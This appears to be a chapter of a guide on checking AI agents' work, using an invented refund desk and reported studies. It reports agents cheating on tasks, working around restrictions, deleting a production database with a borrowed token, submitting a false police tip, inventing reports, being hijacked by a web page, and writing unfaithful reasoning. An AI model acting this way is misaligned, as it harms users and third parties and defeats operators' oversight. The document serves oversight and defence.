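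Operators cannot rely on asking the agent whether it did the work properly. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

### Shortcuts and how often agents cheat

Agents sometimes meet a stated target without doing what the person wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, and warns that human inspection can be an unreliable way to detect it. The laboratory agent that used one fly to represent the whole group also met its target, but the lead researcher called its answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

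An agent's shortcut may harm someone who has never used the agent. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government agency responsible for cyber security, commented on a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes. The assistant made changes in the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. If the user had checked only the booking, they would have noticed nothing wrong.

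The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare how often agents built on 20 different models cheat in 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios are spread over 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the software that scores the agent, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

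| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The rates for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

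Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. If a retailer's platform chooses the model automatically, the refund agent could switch between models at opposite ends of that range without any change on the operators' screens.

However, the percentages at the retailer's refund desk may differ. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so the retailer cannot check how closely they resemble its own work. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a weakness in one of them. A model that cheated in one of every five runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8%.

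### Restrictions worked around: the false police tip

An agent may treat a restriction as an obstacle to its goal and try to get around it. Passi and Singh recount an early case from the software company Sakana AI, which in 2024 was testing a system for automating scientific research. The testers had limited how long each experiment could run. When one took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Someone who looked only at the finished experiment would not have known about the change.

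Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes more recent cases, some of which involved US government websites. The company sorted them into four groups:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
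- It used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request, and said the real-world impact was minimal. It attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction, instead of stopping, when it cannot complete a task as given.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment on 18 July 2026 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information from the public. Claude filled in and submitted a form there indicating that it might know something about an unsolved murder listed on the site.

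Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after Claude sent it, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. It notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police, who had been unaware of the incident, searched their records, found the tip marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it.

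The spam label limited the harm but probably delayed discovery of the error, because the police had no reason to ask who had sent the tip. To Anthropic, a submitted form would have looked like a completed example task. To recognise the error, somebody had to notice that the website was real and that Claude could not know anything about the murder.

Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off web access in all its internal tests, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. This restriction does not depend on anyone noticing the next false tip in time.

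### Action outside the task: the PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, which held the live records its customers were using. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

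On Friday 24 April, Cursor, a programming tool running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it ran into mismatched login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

The agent needed an access token to delete the volume, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also gave permission to delete data. Railway's system did not require confirmation. The volume contained the production database, and Railway stored the volume's backups inside it, so one command deleted both in nine seconds. The most recent usable backup was three months old.

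On Saturday morning, rental staff had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether recovery was possible. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that PocketOS eventually got the data back.

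When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. It also wrote that it had broken a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. Crane calls this a confession, but The Verge advises caution because part of the story comes from the agent itself. Crane was also an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers, and he put much of the blame on Cursor and Railway. Still, the details that matter most for supervision (the token's wide permissions, the missing confirmation and the location of the backups) do not depend on what the agent wrote.

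The rule against destructive commands existed only as an instruction, like the refund agent's rule about injuries. Crane concludes that such text is "advisory, not enforcing". A person watching the agent would have had a few seconds to react and would have needed to know what the token could do, which the company's founder did not know.

Other actions outside the task are easier to see. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes asking Claude Fable 5 to find out why an unwanted scroll bar had appeared on a web page. Willison left the computer for a few minutes and came back to find the agent opening browser windows on the screen, which the request had not mentioned. An operator would not see these windows if the agent ran on a company's server.

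Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public user reports of agents misbehaving. About 43% involve overeagerness, 17% destructive actions and 6% reward hacking. Roughly 79% describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, an AI model sorted them, and many come from websites popular with programmers. They also include only what somebody noticed. People are likely to report a deleted folder, but they may never notice a shortcut that passes every check, so the low figure for reward hacking is poor evidence that it is rare.

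### Retries, planted instructions and handovers between agents

Many tool errors last only a few seconds, so retrying is often the right response. But a retry causes harm when the first attempt did go through. Ordinary payment software can prevent double payments by attaching a unique key to each request and rejecting any repeat with the same key. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model writes its request afresh each time, so the wording may change and the key may not match. The operator might then see one refund for a "cracked lid" and another for a "damaged kettle", and would have to realise that they belong to the same case.

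An agent stuck in a loop can look busy. New steps keep appearing in its trace, and a customer may receive several polite messages saying that their refund is being processed. Better signs of a loop are a case that stays open unusually long and a rising bill for the model.

An agent receives both its instructions and its reading material as text, so it can mistake sentences planted in a web page, email or attached document for part of its assignment. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports a test in which a researcher asked Claude Code to summarise a prepared web page and got it to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed. A request to summarise a page seems harmless, so it gives the operator no reason to watch more closely.

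When several agents share a task, each depends on what the others pass on. Passi and Singh note that one agent may not ask for information it needs, or may pass on only part of what it has. At the retailer, an agent that examines photos might write "crack in lid, possibly old", while the agent that makes the decision receives only "crack in lid". Both would appear to have done their jobs, so an operator would find the mistake only by comparing the first agent's note with what the second received.

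Agents can also copy each other's misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round. Among those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to new problems, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

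After an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated, and when a cheat was only labelled "rejected", most agents copied it. An operator who catches one agent closing cases improperly should therefore check the other agents that can read its work. Removing the example from the shared record may matter as much as correcting the case.

### How small error rates add up

An agent can be very reliable at each step and still make mistakes in a noticeable share of its tasks. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in a task of *n* steps is 1 − *pⁿ*. When *p* is 99.9%, this chance is about 1% for ten steps and about 10% for a hundred.

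| Accuracy per step | Ten-step tasks with an error | Hundred-step tasks with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.6% | 63.4% |

If the refund agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, around 20 of its 2,000 ten-step requests a day would contain an error. Each of the five employees would have about four of these among their 400 cases. Not all of them would end in a wrong refund, because the agent may correct itself or the error may not affect the decision.

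Errors are independent if an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at any other. Errors within a task often aren't independent, because later steps build on earlier ones. Once the refund agent has opened the wrong order, it will probably also use the wrong delivery date and price. At an average accuracy of 99.9% per step, the agent takes 20 wrong steps a day. These could affect 20 requests once each, or two requests at all ten steps, so the share of requests with an error can be anywhere from 0.1% to 1%. When the errors are concentrated in fewer requests, those requests may be much further from the right answer.

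Errors in different tasks are often connected. An agent that handles returns uses the same model, instructions and copy of the returns policy for every customer. If it misreads a new clause about sale goods, it may get every sale-goods request wrong from then on. An average of 20 errors a day could mean seven days with none and 160 on the eighth. A manager who reviewed the agent's work during the first week would find nothing wrong.

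## How to check whether an agent did its work correctly

An operator has no reason to look for an error that shows no sign, so somebody has to check work that appears finished. A useful check has four steps: writing down the expected result before seeing the agent's, inspecting the system the agent changed rather than the agent's report, choosing a test that would give a different result if the work were wrong, and looking for what is missing. Each step addresses a way people missed errors in recent experiments, although the researchers did not test the four steps together.

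### Checking one refund

Suppose a customer of the invented retailer writes that one cup in a set of six arrived broken. The set cost £48, and the returns policy allows a refund for the broken piece only, or £8. The case screen shows "refund paid" and a short summary of the agent's reasons.

Before opening the agent's decision, the operator reads the customer's message, looks at the photo and writes down "£8, one payment, to the card that paid for the order". The note must be this specific because nearly any payment could pass as "a fair refund". Writing it first also makes it harder to lower the standard after seeing the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who had an agent collect all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website. The agent returned five of the six, and the participant noticed but decided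 that five was "probably good enough". That was sensible for recipes, but an operator who accepts £48 because the customer did have a broken cup has unintentionally changed the retailer's policy.

An operator who can't work out the exact result in advance can still check it against a limit or a relationship. For example, a refund can't exceed the price of the item, and the day's refunds on the agent's screen should equal the money that left the retailer's account. The fruit-fly researcher didn't know exactly where each leg would be, but he knew that one line on his graph should rise as the other fell.

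The operator then opens the payment system and finds the refund there. In another task from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant wanted a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

Searching the payment system by order number is safer than using a reference number from the agent's report, because the agent may have invented that number. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which examines whether agents recognise when they should not act, describes a task that required the agent to call a verification tool before proceeding, but the tool was missing. Gemini 3 Flash called no tools, made up quantities of emergency supplies (1,200 bottles of water, for example) and reported a submission ID that did not exist. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not go ahead without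 the tool. An operator who read only Gemini 3 Flash's report would have seen a detailed account of finished work. To check whether the work was done, the operator needs permission to view the system where it should have happened, which the deployer has to arrange beforehand.

For the broken cup, the payment system shows one payment of £48, so the check has found an error. For other errors, choosing the right check takes more thought. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave people a billing program, written by a coding agent, that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

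Operators can check whether a refund agent applies the right return period by looking at requests where the periods lead to different decisions. Suppose customers have 14 days to return sale goods and 30 days to return everything else. If the agent refunds a sale kettle on day 10, the refund is correct under both rules, so it doesn't show whether the agent applies the shorter period. A request on day 20 does show this, because the agent should refuse it for a sale kettle and accept it for any other kettle.

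An operator sees the same pass whether a check is weak or strong, but a pass from a weak check leaves most of the original doubt in place. Suppose 20 of 100 refunds on sale goods are wrong after a change of instructions, and all 80 correct refunds pass the check. If 18 of the wrong ones also pass, 18 of the 98 refunds that passed are wrong, or 18%. If only two of the wrong ones pass, the figure is two out of 82, or 2.4%.

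Finally, the operator looks for what is missing. A case screen lists only what the agent did, so it won't show that the agent never opened a photo. One task in the experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. For six participants, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of them noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

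An agent's statement that it found nothing deserves similar suspicion. In a second case from *AgentAbstain*, Gemini 3 Flash used a substitute for a missing tool and reported "no sign" of a payment schedule. The substitute returned no information about payment schedules, so the agent had no basis for that report. "No earlier refund on this order" could mean that the refund agent checked and found none, or that it never checked.

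An operator can use totals to find missing cases. If 2,000 requests came in, the refunds, refusals, cases waiting for a photo and cases passed to staff should add up to 2,000. On the retailer's normal day, the agent pays 1,500 refunds and passes about 100 cases to staff, so around 400 should be refusals or cases waiting for a photo. An operator who reviews only refunds will miss any customer the agent wrongly refused.

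### Why a reasonable process is weak evidence

People often judge an agent's answer by whether its steps make sense. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well this works in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. The agent was Magentic-UI, which works in a web browser and displays its plan, actions and regular screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results below reflect the combined work of the person and the agent. The results exclude attempts that timed out or hit technical faults.

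| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results | A typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in an online cart | 9 | 1 | The log listed an item that was not in the cart |
| List all tuna appetizers on a website | 10 | 5 | The agent did not scroll through the appetizer section |
| Compare annual passes with daily tickets | 12 | 10 | The agent estimated a price it could not find |

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Several focused on the final answer, or looked further only if something in it seemed unlikely. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

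The second study tested only checking. Participants judged whether the answer to a finished task was right, using one of three summaries that the researchers had made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A short text explained the answer and linked to screenshots. A checklist stated what had to be true for the answer to be correct and what the agent had assumed. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist.

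An agent can follow a reasonable process and still get a wrong answer, but people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process seemed reasonable. Suppose an agent looks up a price, multiplies it by four visits and compares the totals. The operator can't tell from this plan whether the price is right, because the plan would be the same either way. Showing the plan as a flowchart makes it easier to follow, but also makes the operator more likely to miss a wrong price.

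Each summary came with different tasks, only three per person, so some of the gap between 39% and 65% may be due to the tasks. The checklist also took the longest, averaging 525 seconds per task compared with about 390 for the other two. Some participants disliked it because they found it hard to connect to what the agent had done, and went back to the full trace.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore linked the checklist to the trace. Clicking on a requirement showed the relevant step and a highlighted screenshot, and a symbol marked the requirement as met, contradicted or unknown. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

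| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants got 37 of 48 judgements right with the new display and 35 of 48 with the original. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two additional correct judgements were about right answers, which people had rejected with the original display. So the new display helped people recognise errors sooner, but they caught no more of them, and they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer.

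The tick marks may be part of the reason. The researchers based them on the agent's own trace, so the display showed a green tick even if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met. A manager who buys a clearer dashboard for the refund desk could have the same problem, because a dashboard built from the agent's reports makes them more convincing but no more accurate.

Twelve people are too few for precise estimates. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved on recognised errors includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. An operator with hundreds of cases couldn't do each one themselves. The agents ran on GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third. Both models are now old, so the studies are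 better evidence of how people check than of how often current agents are wrong.

### Why a passed test is weak evidence

Software teams often rely on automatic tests, and an operator may have a similar check, such as a green light on a case that has passed the payment system's rules. Dissanayake and colleagues tested what people do when such checks pass but the work is wrong. Their analysis covers 36 people aged 19 to 35 with at least basic knowledge of Python, who each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious error that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a silent error that the tests did not catch in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

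Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors that had a usable result. Dissanayake and colleagues reviewed the recordings to find out where the other attempts failed.

| How far the participant got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
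| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two errors by different routes, one of them by reading and editing the code directly.

Participants did some additional checking in 92% of cases, so laziness doesn't explain these results. The most common problem, in 23 cases, was that the checks were too general, such as running the existing example again or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five cases, the output on the screen revealed the problem, but the participant didn't realise what it meant. Writing down the expected result might have helped there, because a balance of £50 is hard to overlook next to a note that reads "should be zero".

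Participants were also usually confident when they left a silent error in the code, rating their confidence four or five out of five in 34 of 43 cases (79%). Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed the error. A manager therefore can't identify poor checks by asking reviewers how certain they are. Asking how thoroughly they checked works a little better, but only when compared with the same person's usual answer. The 16 participants who fixed one silent error and missed the other rated their thoroughness almost a point higher, on average, for the task in which they fixed the error.

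Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into the repair, so the figures don't prove that a longer look would have revealed the error. But they do suggest that a retailer that gives its staff 60 seconds per case shouldn't expect checks of this kind.

Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants' experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many they fixed. At the refund desk, knowledge of returns is probably the equivalent of programming skill.

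An obvious failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came directly after a task with failing tests, but only one of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people. Over the whole session, participants fixed about 40% of silent errors both before and after a visible failure. This calls for further research, and it gives the retailer a reason not to assume that last week's incident is keeping its staff alert.

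Participants improved more between the two halves of the experiment. After the first three tasks, the researchers told them how their solutions had turned out, and the share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the rise. Still, showing reviewers the specific errors they missed takes a manager little effort.

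The 39% is an average over six errors, and the rates varied widely. Participants fixed the billing error in 75% of cases. Another error made a timetable program merge two classes when one began exactly as the other ended, and participants fixed it in only 8% of cases. The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the errors, and participants wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes. Deciding on refunds also differs from reviewing code. An employee could do better than 39% if they know the policy well, or worse if they have several hundred cases to get through.

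### How far to trust the agent's stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. An operator who reads "the photo shows a crack and the order is 12 days old, so I will refund it" will naturally assume this is why the agent refunded the order.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. First, the model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Researchers test for this by giving the model a hint that changes its answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Second, the model may need to write something to complete its computation, even though the words don't describe that computation. To test for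 this, researchers alter or remove part of the text and see whether the answer gets worse. Third, the model may hide information in its choice and order of words, where a human reader won't see it. Researchers test for this by rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning and seeing whether performance drops.

Models also vary widely in how often their output acknowledges using a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models that anyone can download on 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the output acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. In an earlier experiment that Young cites, the figures were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both models from early 2025. Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords that signal an acknowledgement, and found them in about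 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the answers. An operator who reads only the agent's closing summary is therefore less likely to see an acknowledgement than one who also reads the reasoning.

Exam questions with hints differ from office work, where an agent gets most of its information from tools. An agent's reasoning appears to be less complete when information comes from a tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 downloadable models information about a user's preferences, for example that the user was politically conservative. The information arrived either in the user's message or, in the same words, as the result of a tool call. Among the answers that matched the preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer.

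All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Models were also less open about preferences they had to infer, for instance from an email conversation, than about preferences in a plain summary. So an old note in a customer's file ("complains about everything") might influence the refund agent's decision while its stated reasons mention only the crack.

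Gema and colleagues also told the models to name the source of each piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between messages and tools in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about the user's message. A retailer therefore can't rely on an extra instruction to solve the problem. The study is limited because an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the texts, and it assessed whether the reasoning recorded a decision, not what had caused the answer.

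None of this makes stated reasons worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how far a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision in a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who differed only in one or two details. They expressed the benefit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

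(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

An explanation that raises observers' accuracy from 80% to 85% gains 5 of a possible 20 points, a score of 25%. The models' explanations scored between 11% and 37%. They also helped more than explanations written by other, sometimes stronger, models, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that an outsider lacks.

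However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every observer made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The observers were five AI models, so human operators may benefit more or less from such explanations than the models did.

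Operators can use mistakes in an agent's reasoning more easily than the fact that the reasoning seems sensible. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had agents play simulated poker, where a program could work out the correct move each time. The agents sometimes stated a rule, estimated the relevant numbers correctly and then reached a conclusion that contradicted the rule. These contradictions made up about a third of the Claude Haiku errors that Wang could interpret, and nearly all of them were on the cautious side. Telling the agent to apply its rule mechanically cut them from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. An operator needs no technical knowledge to notice that a refund agent has written "30 days allowed, day 12" and then refused the request.

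A visible mistake in an agent's reasoning is a reason to check its answer, but doesn't prove the answer is wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that models can make an error in their written steps and correct it internally, so that the answer is right even though the written steps are wrong. It also describes the opposite problem. A model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4 worked backwards from the hint, produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4, and presented the result as an ordinary calculation.

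Whether newer models are more faithful depends on the developer and the test. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's tests still find unfaithful reasoning in its models, but less of it in the more powerful ones. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, although it also breaks safety and security restrictions less often. No leading developer publishes results for all three kinds of unfaithfulness, so a retailer can't look up how far to trust the model inside its agent.

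Passi and Singh consider an agent's own account a poor, and possibly harmful, substitute for a proper audit record. The refund agent's stated reasons can still save the operator time by showing where to look. If it writes that the order is 12 days old, the operator can open the order, count the days since delivery, and judge the refund by the recorded date rather than the agent's statement.

### How many refunds to check

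If a full check takes four minutes, checking all 1,500 refunds would take 100 hours a day. The five employees have 40 hours between them, so they can only check a sample. Suppose they check 300 refunds chosen at random, which takes 20 hours, or half of everyone's shift.

If a share *e* of refunds is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one error is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If 1% of refunds are wrong and reviewers check 300, this chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. The chance that reviewers find an error is lower if they miss some of the errors they look at.

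If they notice only a share *d* of the errors, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − (1 − *d* × *e*)ⁿ. With a share of 40%, close to the average in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, it is 1 − 0.996³⁰⁰, or 70%. In other words, on three days out of ten the team would spend 20 hours checking and notice nothing wrong, although the agent had made about 15 wrong refunds that day. (Drawing the 300 from a single day's 1,500 refunds, with no refund checked twice, raises both percentages by about 1.5 points.)

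The table shows the same calculation for other rates. Participants in the same experiment fixed 75% of the easiest kind of error and 8% of the hardest.

| Share of errors that reviewers notice | Chance of noticing at least one in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 75% | 90% | 398 |
| 40% | 70% | 748 |
| 8% | 21% | 3,744 |

At 40%, the 748 checks would take about 50 hours, more than the whole team works in a day. At 8%, the retailer would need to check more refunds than the agent pays in two days. Improving the checks is therefore usually more useful than adding more of them. If clearer expectations and access to the payment system raised the share from 40% to 75%, the team could reach the same 95% with about half as many checks.

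Missed errors also make the agent look more accurate than it is. If 1% of refunds are wrong, a sample of 300 contains three wrong refunds on average. Reviewers who notice 40% of errors would find 1.2 of them, so the retailer would report an error rate of 0.4%. A sample in which reviewers find no errors is also weaker evidence if they miss some. If reviewers notice every error and find none in 300 checks, the retailer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of refunds are wrong. If they notice only 40% of errors, that limit rises to about 2.5%, or 37 wrong refunds a day.

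The retailer can estimate what share of wrong refunds its reviewers catch by adding refunds it knows to be wrong to the review queue. If reviewers catch eight out of 20, the estimate is 40%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from about 19% to 64%. The planted errors should include several kinds, because an average can hide a kind that reviewers always miss. If nobody on the team knows that sale goods have a shorter return period, reviewers will miss every error involving that rule, however many refunds they check.

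Random sampling is also inefficient when errors are concentrated in a small group of cases. Suppose the agent refunds 30 tea sets a day and overpays on ten of them. A random sample of 300 refunds will contain about two of the ten, and reviewers who notice 40% of errors will have a 57% chance of catching at least one. If they check all 30 tea set refunds instead, they have a 99% chance with a tenth of the work. Operators can use the weak spots and latest changes listed on the operating sheet to choose which groups to check in full.

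Such targeted checks only find problems that somebody already suspects, so the retailer should also spend part of its time checking a random sample. The sample should come from all 2,000 requests, including refusals and closed cases. A computer should select it, because people may prefer cases that are quick to check.

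## Approving, pausing and stopping an agent

Checking finished work rarely recovers money that the refund agent has already paid out. To prevent such losses, the retailer can require a person's approval before some actions, at what engineers call a checkpoint. It can also let operators stop the agent while it is working.

### Which actions need approval

Version 1.5 of the framework from IMDA suggests four categories of checkpoint:

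- High-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in health care or law, or doing something that could make the company liable.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment.
- Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's task or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
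- Limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

Nearly everything important the refund agent does is irreversible. On a normal day it pays 1,500 refunds and sends at least 2,000 emails. If the five employees had to approve all of these, each would have 700 approvals in a shift, or about 41 seconds for each. People who approve that many requests tend to stop reading them (approval fatigue), so the retailer can't use irreversibility as its only test for which actions need approval.

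In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance. ASD’s ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. If the invented retailer also considers whether an action is unusual, it might arrive at these rules:

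| Action | Possible harm | Can staff undo it? | Unusual? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Very low | Nothing to undo | No | No approval |
| Ask a customer for a photo | Low | No | No | No approval, but standard wording |
| First refund on an order, up to £150 | Moderate | Rarely | No | No approval, but the payment waits 30 minutes |
| Refund above £150 | Higher | Rarely | No | Approval |
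| Second refund on the same order | Moderate | Rarely | Yes | Approval |
| Reply to a customer who reports an injury | High | No | Yes | Staff write the reply |
| Delete a customer's record | High | No | Yes | The agent has no permission |

The rule about second refunds is meant to catch an agent that splits a large refund in two. If 90 refunds a day exceed £150 and another 30 are second refunds, each employee has 24 approvals a day. At four minutes each, these take 96 minutes, or a fifth of the shift.

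The six agencies advise that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. An agent that has misunderstood a situation is also likely to misjudge the risk of its next step. The PocketOS agent misjudged its deletion in this way, so a rule to ask before doing anything dangerous might not have made it ask.

The payment system, rather than the agent's instructions, should enforce the checkpoint so that the refund agent cannot skip it. IMDA gives the same advice to companies that use OpenClaw. The agent may still ask for help more often than the rules require, and ASD's ACSC recommends that agents stop and pass a case to a person when they are uncertain.

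### What an approval request should show

IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests that explain the risk and leave out long logs and raw data. It also suggests including a confidence score where useful, although a score of 90% helps an operator only if the agent is right about 90% of the time when it gives that score. The operator can approve or reject a simple action, but for a complicated one it may be better to let them edit the agent's plan. A company can also require written reasons for decisions about high-risk actions.

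Engineers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, use a programming agent called CodeBuddy. By default it can read files without asking, but it needs approval to edit them, run commands on the computer or fetch web pages. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. Users can relax these settings for a low-risk project, such as an internal documentation site.

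When CodeBuddy proposes a complex command, it adds an explanation in plain language. IMDA gives the example of a line of code that few non-programmers could read. According to the explanation, the command will make a full backup of a database, compress it and save it in a named folder with today's date. CodeBuddy also tells the user that they will have to enter the database password and that the original database will not change.

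A non-specialist can judge this explanation much more easily than the code, but it leaves out a side effect. The command creates an unencrypted copy of the whole database, which gives a thief a second place to steal it from. Someone unaware of this could reasonably approve the backup without considering who can open the folder. A request should therefore mention anything new that an action leaves behind, even if the original data is unchanged.

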